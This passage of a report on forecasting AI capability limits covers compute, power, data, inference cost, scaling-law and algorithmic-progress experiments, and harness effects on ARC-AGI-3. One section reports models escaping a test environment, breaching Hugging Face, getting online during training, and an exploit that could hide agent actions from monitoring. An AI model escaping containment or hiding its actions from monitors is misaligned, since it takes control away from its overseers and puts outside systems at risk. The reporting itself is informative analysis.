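That is nearly eight times the compute of the largest known training run, which Epoch AI identifies as Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger unreported runs may exist, since Costa's audit found no compute estimate for any of the closed 2026 models in its sample.

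The same building could support a training run of anywhere from about 1 to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, depending on how it is used. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double the original estimate. But Epoch AI lists three companies as users of Colossus 2, and the industry divides its AI power demand about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models). A run might therefore get only a third of the site, which would provide 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Safety measures also use computation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new security controls add an average of 20% to the computation needed for parts of training.

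No single site can therefore complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days in 2026. Epoch AI's list of planned sites suggests that this will change in November 2027, when the QTS data centre at Cedar Rapids is due to reach the equivalent of 3.5 million H100s, enough for 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the same calculation. The limit will last longer if construction is delayed.

### Why the limits bind together

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether developers could keep increasing training computation about fourfold each year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

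| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

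Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Epoch AI also converts images and sound into tokens. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

These constraints can't be treated as separate entries on a list. A chip without electricity is useless, so the number that matters is

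$$N_{\text{usable}} = \min\left(N,\ \frac{P}{w}\right),$$

where $P$ is the available power and $w$ is the power each chip needs, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI put $w$ at 1,700 watts for an H100 and expected efficiency to improve fourfold by 2030, which would bring it down to 425 watts for the same computing power. Its central estimate of 100 million H100 equivalents would then need about 43 GW. But its central estimate of power for the best-supplied developer was only 8 GW, enough for 19 million. A forecaster who used the chip estimate alone would get a ceiling of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than four times too high by Epoch AI's own reckoning.

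The separate effects of adding chips and adding power don't sum to their combined effect. If a developer has exactly enough power for its chips, doubling only the chips or only the power adds no computation, but doubling both doubles it.

Spreading a run across several campuses relaxes the power limit but makes communication harder, because the sites must exchange enormous amounts of data quickly. Epoch AI thought the amount of data was manageable, but delay also limits training, since each step has to wait for the last. If a step takes at least one second, a 100-day run can have at most 8.64 million steps, no matter how many chips it uses. Processing more text in each step helps, but beyond a certain amount the extra text yields less and less improvement. Larger models also take longer per step. Delay hardly matters for the runs planned now, but it could stop a developer with almost unlimited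 power and chips from scaling further.

The low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data all fall below 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the chance that a run of that size is feasible depends on whether those shortages would occur together. Suppose each of the three has an 80% chance of allowing the run. If they are independent, the chance that all three allow it is 51%. If either all of them allow it or none do, perhaps because they all depend on investment, the chance is 80%. Epoch AI called the run "likely" feasible in one sentence and "very likely" possible in the next, which is about the difference between 51% and 80%.

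### How the estimates have changed since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) again found that growth could continue to 2030. It gave three credible reasons growth might depart from the trend: a shortage of chips or energy, which is the only engineering limit of the three; a change in how society coordinates AI development, such as tight regulation or a loss of investor confidence; and a change in how developers make AI, such as automating much of the research.

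*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reported that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported that, if the trends held, the leading machine of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. Power again looked like the hardest of the three to get.

By 2026 the record for computing power at a single site was doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power capacity was doubling every ten. These rates imply that computing power per watt at the record sites grows by about 43% a year, faster than the 28% Epoch AI assumed in 2024. The comparison is rough because it rests on a few sites with different chips, but it suggests that a given amount of electrical power will support more computing than expected. The Anthropic-Amazon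 site at New Carlisle already has about 1.1 GW, near the bottom of the range that Epoch AI had given for a single campus in 2030.

If training compute grows about threefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. The supply of new AI chips, measured in computing power, has grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Leading developers can outgrow that supply for a while by taking a larger share, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled that year, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold annually. If all three companies grew at OpenAI's rate and the stock kept tripling each year, they would be using all of it in about five years.

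The limits also depend on who is building. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A 100-day run there would reach about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A configuration that is feasible for one owner can therefore be years away for another.

### Data and time

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. That would rule out much larger training runs that rely mainly on fresh human writing, but developers could still train at that scale using other data.

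Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, often on artificial tasks with automatic feedback, have begun to use as much computation as the initial training on text, or more. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. But a developer can let the model search at length for good answers and then train the next version on the best of them, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. This works best where a simulator or a proof checker can check the answers, so the data limit no longer fully applies to mathematics and code. Nobody can say when the limit will ease for subjects where only people can judge the answers.

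*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, gives a more pessimistic forecast, in which training computation grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–29. It also suggests that current methods of training models to reason may mostly bring out abilities they already had. Matching the progress of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release could then take 20 to 25 years. Much of this forecast depends on whether reasoning training creates new abilities, and the excellent results in mathematics don't show whether it does so in fields where answers can't be marked automatically.

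Time limits the size of a run in a less obvious way. Nothing stops a developer from training one model for ten years, but a shorter run that started later would beat it. Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date, and a run lasting $L$ years has to use the chips and methods available when it starts. If these improve by a factor of $G$ each year, the useful computation is proportional to

$$L \times G^{-L},$$

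which is largest when $L = 1/\ln G$. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms together give a $G$ of about 10, so the best length is around five months. Counting only better algorithms, with a $G$ of 3, it is eleven months. Real developers can change methods or add chips partway through, which makes longer runs more attractive. Epoch AI assumed two to nine months. If progress slowed, very long runs would become worthwhile and this limit would loosen.

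Building the infrastructure for an AI system takes longer than training it. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, while Epoch AI allowed three to five years for a rapid expansion of the power supply. Forecasters can therefore count much of the hardware that will be available in 2028, because it is already on order or under construction.

### How many agents can run, and for how long

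A developer also has to run the finished model, and often runs out of memory before computing power. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and each takes up one byte. The model then fills 1,000 gigabytes. Each agent needs another 10 gigabytes to hold 200,000 tokens of text in its context window. These figures are assumptions, since developers of closed models rarely publish them.

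An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group of 32 has 2,560. After loading one copy of the model, the group has room for

$$\frac{2{,}560 - 1{,}000}{10} = 156\ \text{agents}.$$

A thousand agents need seven such groups, or 224 chips. The chips have to read the whole model and all the stored context to write one token for each agent. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so no agent can write more than about 42 tokens a second. The arithmetic needs only about a fifth of the chips' computing capacity. Allowing for delays, 20 tokens a second per agent is a reasonable working figure.

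At that speed each agent writes about 12 million tokens in a week. But it fills its 200,000-token window in under three hours, so it must summarise its work or store notes elsewhere to keep going. This supports the earlier decision to exclude systems that run for days with only a context window. A larger window would delay the problem, but doubling it would cut the number of agents per group from 156 to 78 and lengthen the wait before each reply. Epoch AI found that this wait grows with the square of the context length for GPT-5.6 Sol, so doubling a long context would make the wait about four times as long. For Claude Opus 5 it found that the wait grows almost in proportion to the context length, so it would roughly double.

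On these assumptions, Colossus 2 could run about 5.4 million agents at once, or 1.8 million on a third of its capacity. The true number could be quite different, because an "H100 equivalent" measures arithmetic speed, not memory. A thousand agents would use 0.02% of the site. A billion could not run there in 2026 without a much smaller model or much shorter contexts.

Money is the tighter limit for most users. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. At that price the 224 chips cost $11.2 million, and if they last four years, a week's use comes to about $54,000 before electricity and staff. A customer who pays by the token, at an assumed $10 per million, would pay about $120,000 for the agents' output. Agent software also often sends earlier text back to the model at every step. If each agent resends 100,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes,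 that adds about $600,000, even at a discounted price of 50 cents per million. Many large companies could afford the total for an important project, but few small ones could.

Cost limits may also become outdated quickly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, which would reduce the cost of a $720,000 week to $45,000 in two years. Epoch AI reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. But *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also says that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so providers may ration access or keep prices high.

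It is also unclear how long investors will pay for expansion. Epoch AI noted in June 2026 that capital spending at five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations. In August it studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. These findings can both be true as long as lenders and shareholders fund the spending that operating cash doesn't cover.

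### Disputed limits on language models

Some critics think no amount of scaling will turn language models into general intelligence. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) proposes 23 constraints drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one doesn't bring progress on the rest. One constraint is symbol grounding. According to this argument, a language model connects words to other words, while people build their concepts by seeing and handling the things that words refer to.

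Genewein and colleagues discuss a related limit, the "abstraction barrier", which is the idea that models can recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, where the text includes only the science known before Newton, and think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity. Nobody can run this experiment properly, because people before Newton wrote far too little text to train such a model.

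A theoretical argument on the other side is that predicting a very wide range of data well requires general methods of finding patterns. Genewein and colleagues describe an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every computable explanation of what it observes and plans accordingly. No computer can run AIXI, but large-scale training can be seen as a rough approximation to its predictive part. Genewein and colleagues see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to taking the current approach much further, though they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

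The strongest recent evidence against a low ceiling comes from mathematics. Genewein and colleagues cite 2026 work in which AI systems proved a result about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and produced hundreds of manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar puzzle games are also relevant, because Bakshi's own definition of general intelligence emphasises learning new skills efficiently. But those scores depended heavily on the harness, so they measure the whole system, not just the language model.

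The critics can point out that mathematicians supplied the concepts and proof checkers supplied reliable feedback. Current models also have trouble learning continuously after training, handling very long contexts and planning robustly. Giving them more time to think helps, but Genewein and colleagues say the gains level off fairly quickly. They report "relatively broad consensus" that today's standard methods need further ingredients to reach human-level general intelligence. The main disagreement is over whether those ingredients will be added to language models or replace them.

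Claims that AI systems need bodies mix two ideas. The first is that a mind needs a body to have meaningful concepts. Humans are the only example of general intelligence, as Bakshi acknowledges, so it is hard to separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. The second is that theories about the physical world need physical tests, which is much harder to dispute. But an AI system without a body could send its experiments to a laboratory, so the need for physical tests limits the speed of discovery without ruling out disembodied systems.

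A forecaster shouldn't use these claims to remove language models from the feasible set, because none of them is a measured limit like the power supply of a data centre. Anyone with enough chips can build and run a language model, and the dispute is about how well it would perform. It is fairest to calculate the ceiling with and without the supposed barrier. The barrier may make no difference for many tasks, since software maintenance, for example, probably doesn't require concepts that no human has had. Even if each model stalls near human level, a large team of copies might go further.

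### Systems that developers decide not to run

Laws and company policies are the easiest limits to change, because changing them doesn't require building anything. Legislators can require licences or tests above a certain amount of training computation, but these rules apply only where authorities enforce them, and competition between countries creates pressure to relax them. A developer can act faster than a legislature, but its policies are narrower in scope.

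In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly. In September a model in training got online, although it was supposed to have no internet access, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

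NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October after that pause. Part of the restriction remains, as OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company intends to continue this until it considers its safeguards adequate. OpenAI has given no date.

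The missing combination is therefore "frontier model in training" with "live internet". OpenAI had the model and the tools, and had run similar combinations before, so no engineering limit ruled it out. A forecast of what OpenAI will train next month should exclude this combination, but a forecast of what any developer could build should include it, because a competitor may not follow OpenAI's policy.

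Even for OpenAI, a ban makes a configuration less likely but does not rule it out. The September model was already supposed to be offline. When OpenAI later used AI agents to probe its defences, the agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost every service it had left connected. OpenAI says it has fixed these flaws. The Straits Times's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

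## Experiments on the ingredients of training

An AI system's performance depends on the data and algorithms used to train it as well as the amount of computation, so a forecaster has to account for all three. Many forecasts do this by multiplying the gains. If a developer gets ten times the computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, the forecaster counts this as thirty times as much "effective" computation. Multiplying gains is the same as adding their logarithms, so this method also assumes additive effects, but on a logarithmic scale. Experimenters can test the assumption by changing the ingredients separately and then together.

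### Model size and training data

Developers track the training of a language model by its *loss*, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula, often called the Chinchilla law, to the final losses of many training runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

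Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. The exponents set how quickly each shrinks. The fitted values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, which give these losses:

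| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Model term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.133 |
| 100 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.074 | 0.281 | 2.045 |
| 10 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.162 | 0.148 | 1.999 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.074 | 0.148 | 1.912 |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.074 | 0.536 | 2.300 |

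Multiplying the parameters $N$ by ten cuts the loss by 0.088, multiplying the data $D$ by ten cuts it by 0.134, and doing both cuts it by the sum, about 0.22. The interaction is zero because no term contains both $N$ and $D$.

Model size $N$ and the amount of data $D$ have additive effects on the loss, but training takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can't choose them separately. In the last row, the developer trains a larger model on less data, and the loss goes up. With a tenfold larger budget, the best split is a model about 2.8 times the size and about 3.5 times as much data.

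Also, when the reductions in loss from two innovations add up, the equivalent increases in computation do not simply multiply. Under the formula, the computation needed for a given loss is proportional to $(L-1.69)^{-6.5}$. Suppose a model's loss is 0.4 above the minimum and two innovations each reduce it by 0.05. Either one alone is equivalent to 2.4 times the computation. Together they are equivalent to 6.5 times, which is more than the product of their separate effects, 5.7.

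Some researchers doubt that the interaction between model size and data is zero. *Skaling* (2026) finds that additive formulas make systematic errors at the edges of the tested range, and that adding an exponent linking model size to data cuts extrapolation error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Two formulas that fit the same runs almost equally well can also give forecasters very different limits on performance. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted 117 training runs with the additive formula and with Farseer, a formula from *Predictable Scale* (2025) in which the benefit of data depends on model size. The mean errors were 1.03% and 0.82%, respectively, but the additive fit implies that loss can never fall below about 0.22, while the Farseer fit implies no floor.

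### Removing one innovation at a time

Algorithms are harder to put into a formula because they aren't quantities. Ho and colleagues' influential 2024 estimate was that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from.

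The experiments started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter version of the modern Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. They then replaced one feature at a time with an older version and measured how many times as much computation the model needed to reach the same loss. This ratio is the *compute-equivalent gain* of the newer version.

| Newer version | What it changes | Gain |
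|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU for GeLU | the function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| rotary for sinusoidal encoding | how the model keeps track of word order | 1.44× |
| normalising before each block, not after | when the model rescales its internal values | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm for LayerNorm | how it rescales them | 1.09× |
| newer learning-rate schedules | how training slows down towards the end | under 1.05× |
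| AdamW for SGD | the rule that updates the parameters | 1.7–1.9× |

Next they built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the old activation function, word-order encoding, normalisation and schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

The removal tests in Gundlach and colleagues' paper overestimate the total gain, which suggests that at least some of the modern innovations depend on each other. Suppose two innovations double efficiency together and do nothing alone. Removing either one halves efficiency, so the tests predict a gain of 2 × 2 = 4 when the true gain is 2. If either innovation were enough by itself, removing one would have no effect, and the tests would predict no gain. Gundlach and colleagues call the gains "sub-multiplicative", which sounds as if the innovations overlap,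 but their explanation fits dependence. They compare the tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where the engine would probably run worse than it did in a Model T.

A forecaster would then overstate the total if they removed parts from the new system, and understate it if they added the parts one by one to the old system.

The size of the effect is less certain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. The paper also makes a second comparison that goes back to the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence and carries forward a running memory. There the separate gains multiply to 21.7 and the measured total is 7.9 (another passage gives 16.7 and 6.3). The product is about 2.7 times the measured total, roughly the same ratio as 3.55 to 1.33. But it includes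 the same four replacements, so this is mostly the same discrepancy counted again.

Either way, the tests leave most of the 22,000× gain unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues add estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token (2×), better datasets (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×). Multiplying these by the 7.9× gives about 76×, but different people measured the gains separately, so even that total may be wrong by a fair amount.

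### Why the value of an algorithm depends on scale

To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, Retro Transformers and modern Transformers at sizes up to 29 million parameters. For each design, they fitted a curve in which the loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9 falls as a power of the computation $C$. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

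The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the gap between them hardly changes with scale. The LSTM's is lower. If the LSTM's excess loss falls as $C^{-p}$ and the Transformer's as $C^{-q}$, the LSTM needs more computation to match the Transformer by a factor that grows as

$$C^{\,q/p-1} = C^{\,0.093/0.067-1} \approx C^{\,0.39}.$$

Every tenfold increase in computation therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger. In the paper's first version, the advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ operations and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. How much more efficient a Transformer is than an LSTM depends on how much computation is available.

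The second innovation that depended on scale was a change in how developers divided computation between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra computation into larger models. Under that advice, a developer with ten times the computation would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data, compared with the 2.8 and 3.5 times given above. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change using the Chinchilla formula, rather than measuring it by experiment. The gain is 3.7× at the amount of computation they used for 2023 (1.3 × 10²² operations) and grows with more computation.

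At that budget, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed 352×, the new split 3.7× and everything else 2.6×. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360×, although the abstract gives 6,930×. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, so progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions may have come mostly from two inventions and much more hardware.

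*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that this rules out the usual model, in which capability is algorithm quality times training computation, $A \cdot T$. As an extreme alternative it offers

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \cdot T.$$

With $A = 100$ and $T = 10$, capability is 100. Doubling the quality of the algorithms doesn't raise capability, because there isn't enough computation to use the better algorithms, while doubling the computation raises it to 400. Actual training is surely somewhere in between.

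### How far small experiments reach

The exponents come from small training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses the first version, notes that the LSTM experiments stop below 10¹⁷ operations while the conclusions extend to 10²³. The post calls this heroic extrapolation and points out that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' own sensitivity test, varying the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ operations, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The statistical error on each exponent is tiny, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the LSTMs were badly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers but very little time on large LSTMs.

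Coming within a factor of seven of the original estimate of 22,000 is also weak confirmation, because that estimate is uncertain. It assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. One critic argues that the correlation between large budgets and good algorithms could have inflated the estimate tenfold, and one of the estimate's co-authors, writing for Epoch AI, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

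Evidence from larger scales is indirect but mostly supports the idea that an algorithm's value depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the paper understates the effect because it assumes a constant 2× gain from mixture-of-experts, while two later studies estimate gains of 7× and 20× at larger budgets, and still rising. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. It also reports that DeepSeek-V3's most useful innovations work best at scale. Small tests could miss such innovations completely.

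### Data and algorithms on one grid

Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Patel and Han ran experiments on datasets, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They used seven published model recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained all 49 combinations and scored them on fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, and six years of better recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Patel and Han conclude that the two improvements are mostly independent, because a formula that adds a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid.

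Their other figures fit that conclusion badly. Newer recipes gave a gain of 1.24× per year and newer data gave 1.51×, which multiply to 1.87×. But moving from the oldest pair of recipe and data to the newest gave only 1.57× per year. Over six years that is about 15×, compared with about 44× if the separate gains multiplied. An additive formula can fit most of a grid and still miss the corner where both recipe and data are newest, which is the one forecasters care about. Some of the shortfall may be noise, since each cell of the grid had a single run and some multipliers depend on extrapolation.

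Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. They also suspect that better training recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible.

### Improvements after the main training run

Developers also improve a model after its main training run, for instance by teaching it to use a browser. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many such techniques by how much extra training computation would have given the same improvement. If a model trained with $C$ operations does as well with the technique as a model trained with $C'$ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

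In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model trained as a checker picked the best. Together they outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 26 times. Training the checker took about 0.05% of the computation used in the original training, but answering each problem now took 200 times as much computation.

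These are 2023 figures for old models, and Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers. Their evidence on stacking is still instructive. Researchers at Google had trained a model on carefully cleaned scientific text, then also let it answer many times and submit the most common answer. These are the rough estimates of the gain on four tests:

| Test | Cleaned data | Cleaned data and voting | Extra factor from voting |
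|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| GSM8k | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

Depending on the test, adding the same technique to the same model improved results as much as multiplying its training computation by anywhere from 1.2 to 700. Davidson and colleagues find some of these numbers implausibly high. A huge number can mean that extra training barely helps on that test, so matching any improvement through training alone would take far more computation.

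Adding another technique to a model doesn't always improve it. When the developers of AlphaCode, a programming system, added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters, its success rate went from 6.7% to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and finally 12.2%. Davidson and colleagues expected researchers to keep combining techniques, but said it was an open question how much improvement combinations could bring in total.

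### Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools

Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that a program can check, usually after the model has written out a long chain of reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as using ten times the pretraining computation would have. That estimate includes the gains from both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so a forecaster who multiplies it by a separate gain for longer reasoning counts the reasoning twice.

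Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning complements the main training run. A model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward, and Forethought cites several studies in which small models level off far below large ones. Forethought calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and knows of no clean measurement of how the gain changes with computation.

These experiments don't settle whether the gains from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tool use add up, overlap or reinforce one another. Settling that would take eight scores, covering short and long reasoning, with and without tools, before and after reinforcement learning. It would also take four separate reinforcement-learning runs, one for each combination of reasoning length and tool access, because training with tools produces a different model from training without them.

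The test would also have to leave room for improvement. Suppose a model scores 60%, either of two changes raises it to 90%, and both together raise it to 99%. In percentage points, the changes seem to overlap heavily, since adding their separate gains would give 120%. In odds, each change multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 6, which predicts 98.2% for the pair. The actual score is 99%, so by this measure they reinforce each other slightly.

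### What a forecaster can multiply

Gains can be multiplied, like conditional probabilities, when each was measured on top of the one before, at the same scale and on the same test. Davidson and colleagues multiply two gains for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Training on human examples gave a gain of more than 30×, and reinforcement learning gave a further gain of more than 130×, for a combined gain of more than 3,900×. This figure applies only to following instructions, and there was no gain on many other language tests.

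The products of separately measured gains were too high by a factor of about 2.7 in one experiment and 3 in the other. Dividing by 3 would not correct all such products, because tests that add parts to an old system could make them too low.

Yearly growth rates are among the least safe numbers to multiply. If training computation triples every year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 50% a year without any new inventions. A forecaster who counts that growth as algorithmic progress and multiplies it by the growth in computation will get the past roughly right. But if the forecaster then removes only the computation factor to predict what happens when computation stops growing, the forecast will wrongly keep the 50% growth. Using the paper's first version, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the actual path of computation,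 but only every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations.

Progress at fixed computation might be faster than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up, in which case they could look for other kinds if computation were held fixed.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. Similar growth rates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that, of three well-known estimates that all imply costs halving every six to eight months, two concern training and the third concerns running a finished model.

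A forecaster who can pay for only one more experiment should therefore train a model with the full combination of changes, at the largest scale the budget allows. This run won't show how much each change contributed, but a capability ceiling depends on their combined effect.

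## Experiments on the system around the model

In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize reported two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The same trained model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods of managing context.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model can carry forward any notes it writes, but not the private reasoning it produces before each move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses "compaction", which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

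The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at all six levels, so they can be compared more fairly at the same level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
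| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Going from no reasoning to maximum effort added 27.5 points with the standard harness but only 1.9 with the adapter, an interaction of −25.6. Most of that comes from the top of the scale, since a score of 96.7% can rise by only 3.3 points. In odds, maximum effort multiplies the score by 3.1 with the standard harness and 2.4 with the adapter, which is a much smaller difference. (Odds are only a rough guide here, because the score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with humans.)

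Higher spending doesn't explain the gap. At maximum effort the adapter run cost $17,332 and the standard run $26,098.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers an explanation based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the official harness put Sol in unfamiliar conditions. A model that another company had trained to rely on written notes might be hurt less by the official harness.

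Both comparisons changed two features at once, so neither shows how much each feature contributed. Measuring that would take two more runs, each with only one feature turned on. The results also come from one family of games with fixed rules and clear goals, and the gap could be much smaller on other work.

The 99.9% also doesn't measure Astra's progress over Sol, because Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including the technology news site's own writers, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8%.

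The standard harness is useful for comparing models, but a forecaster estimating the capability ceiling should use the best harness available. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. Astra wrote its own maze solvers, planners and models of each game. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have little room left to improve, but a harness like this could raise the ceiling further on harder tasks.

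### One agent or a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. They ran nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks, and eight models in the same arrangements on two more. The arrangements were:

- a single agent
- independent agents, whose answers the software joins together without checking
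- decentralised agents, which debate with each other
- centralised agents, which work under an orchestrator that assigns tasks and checks results
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents

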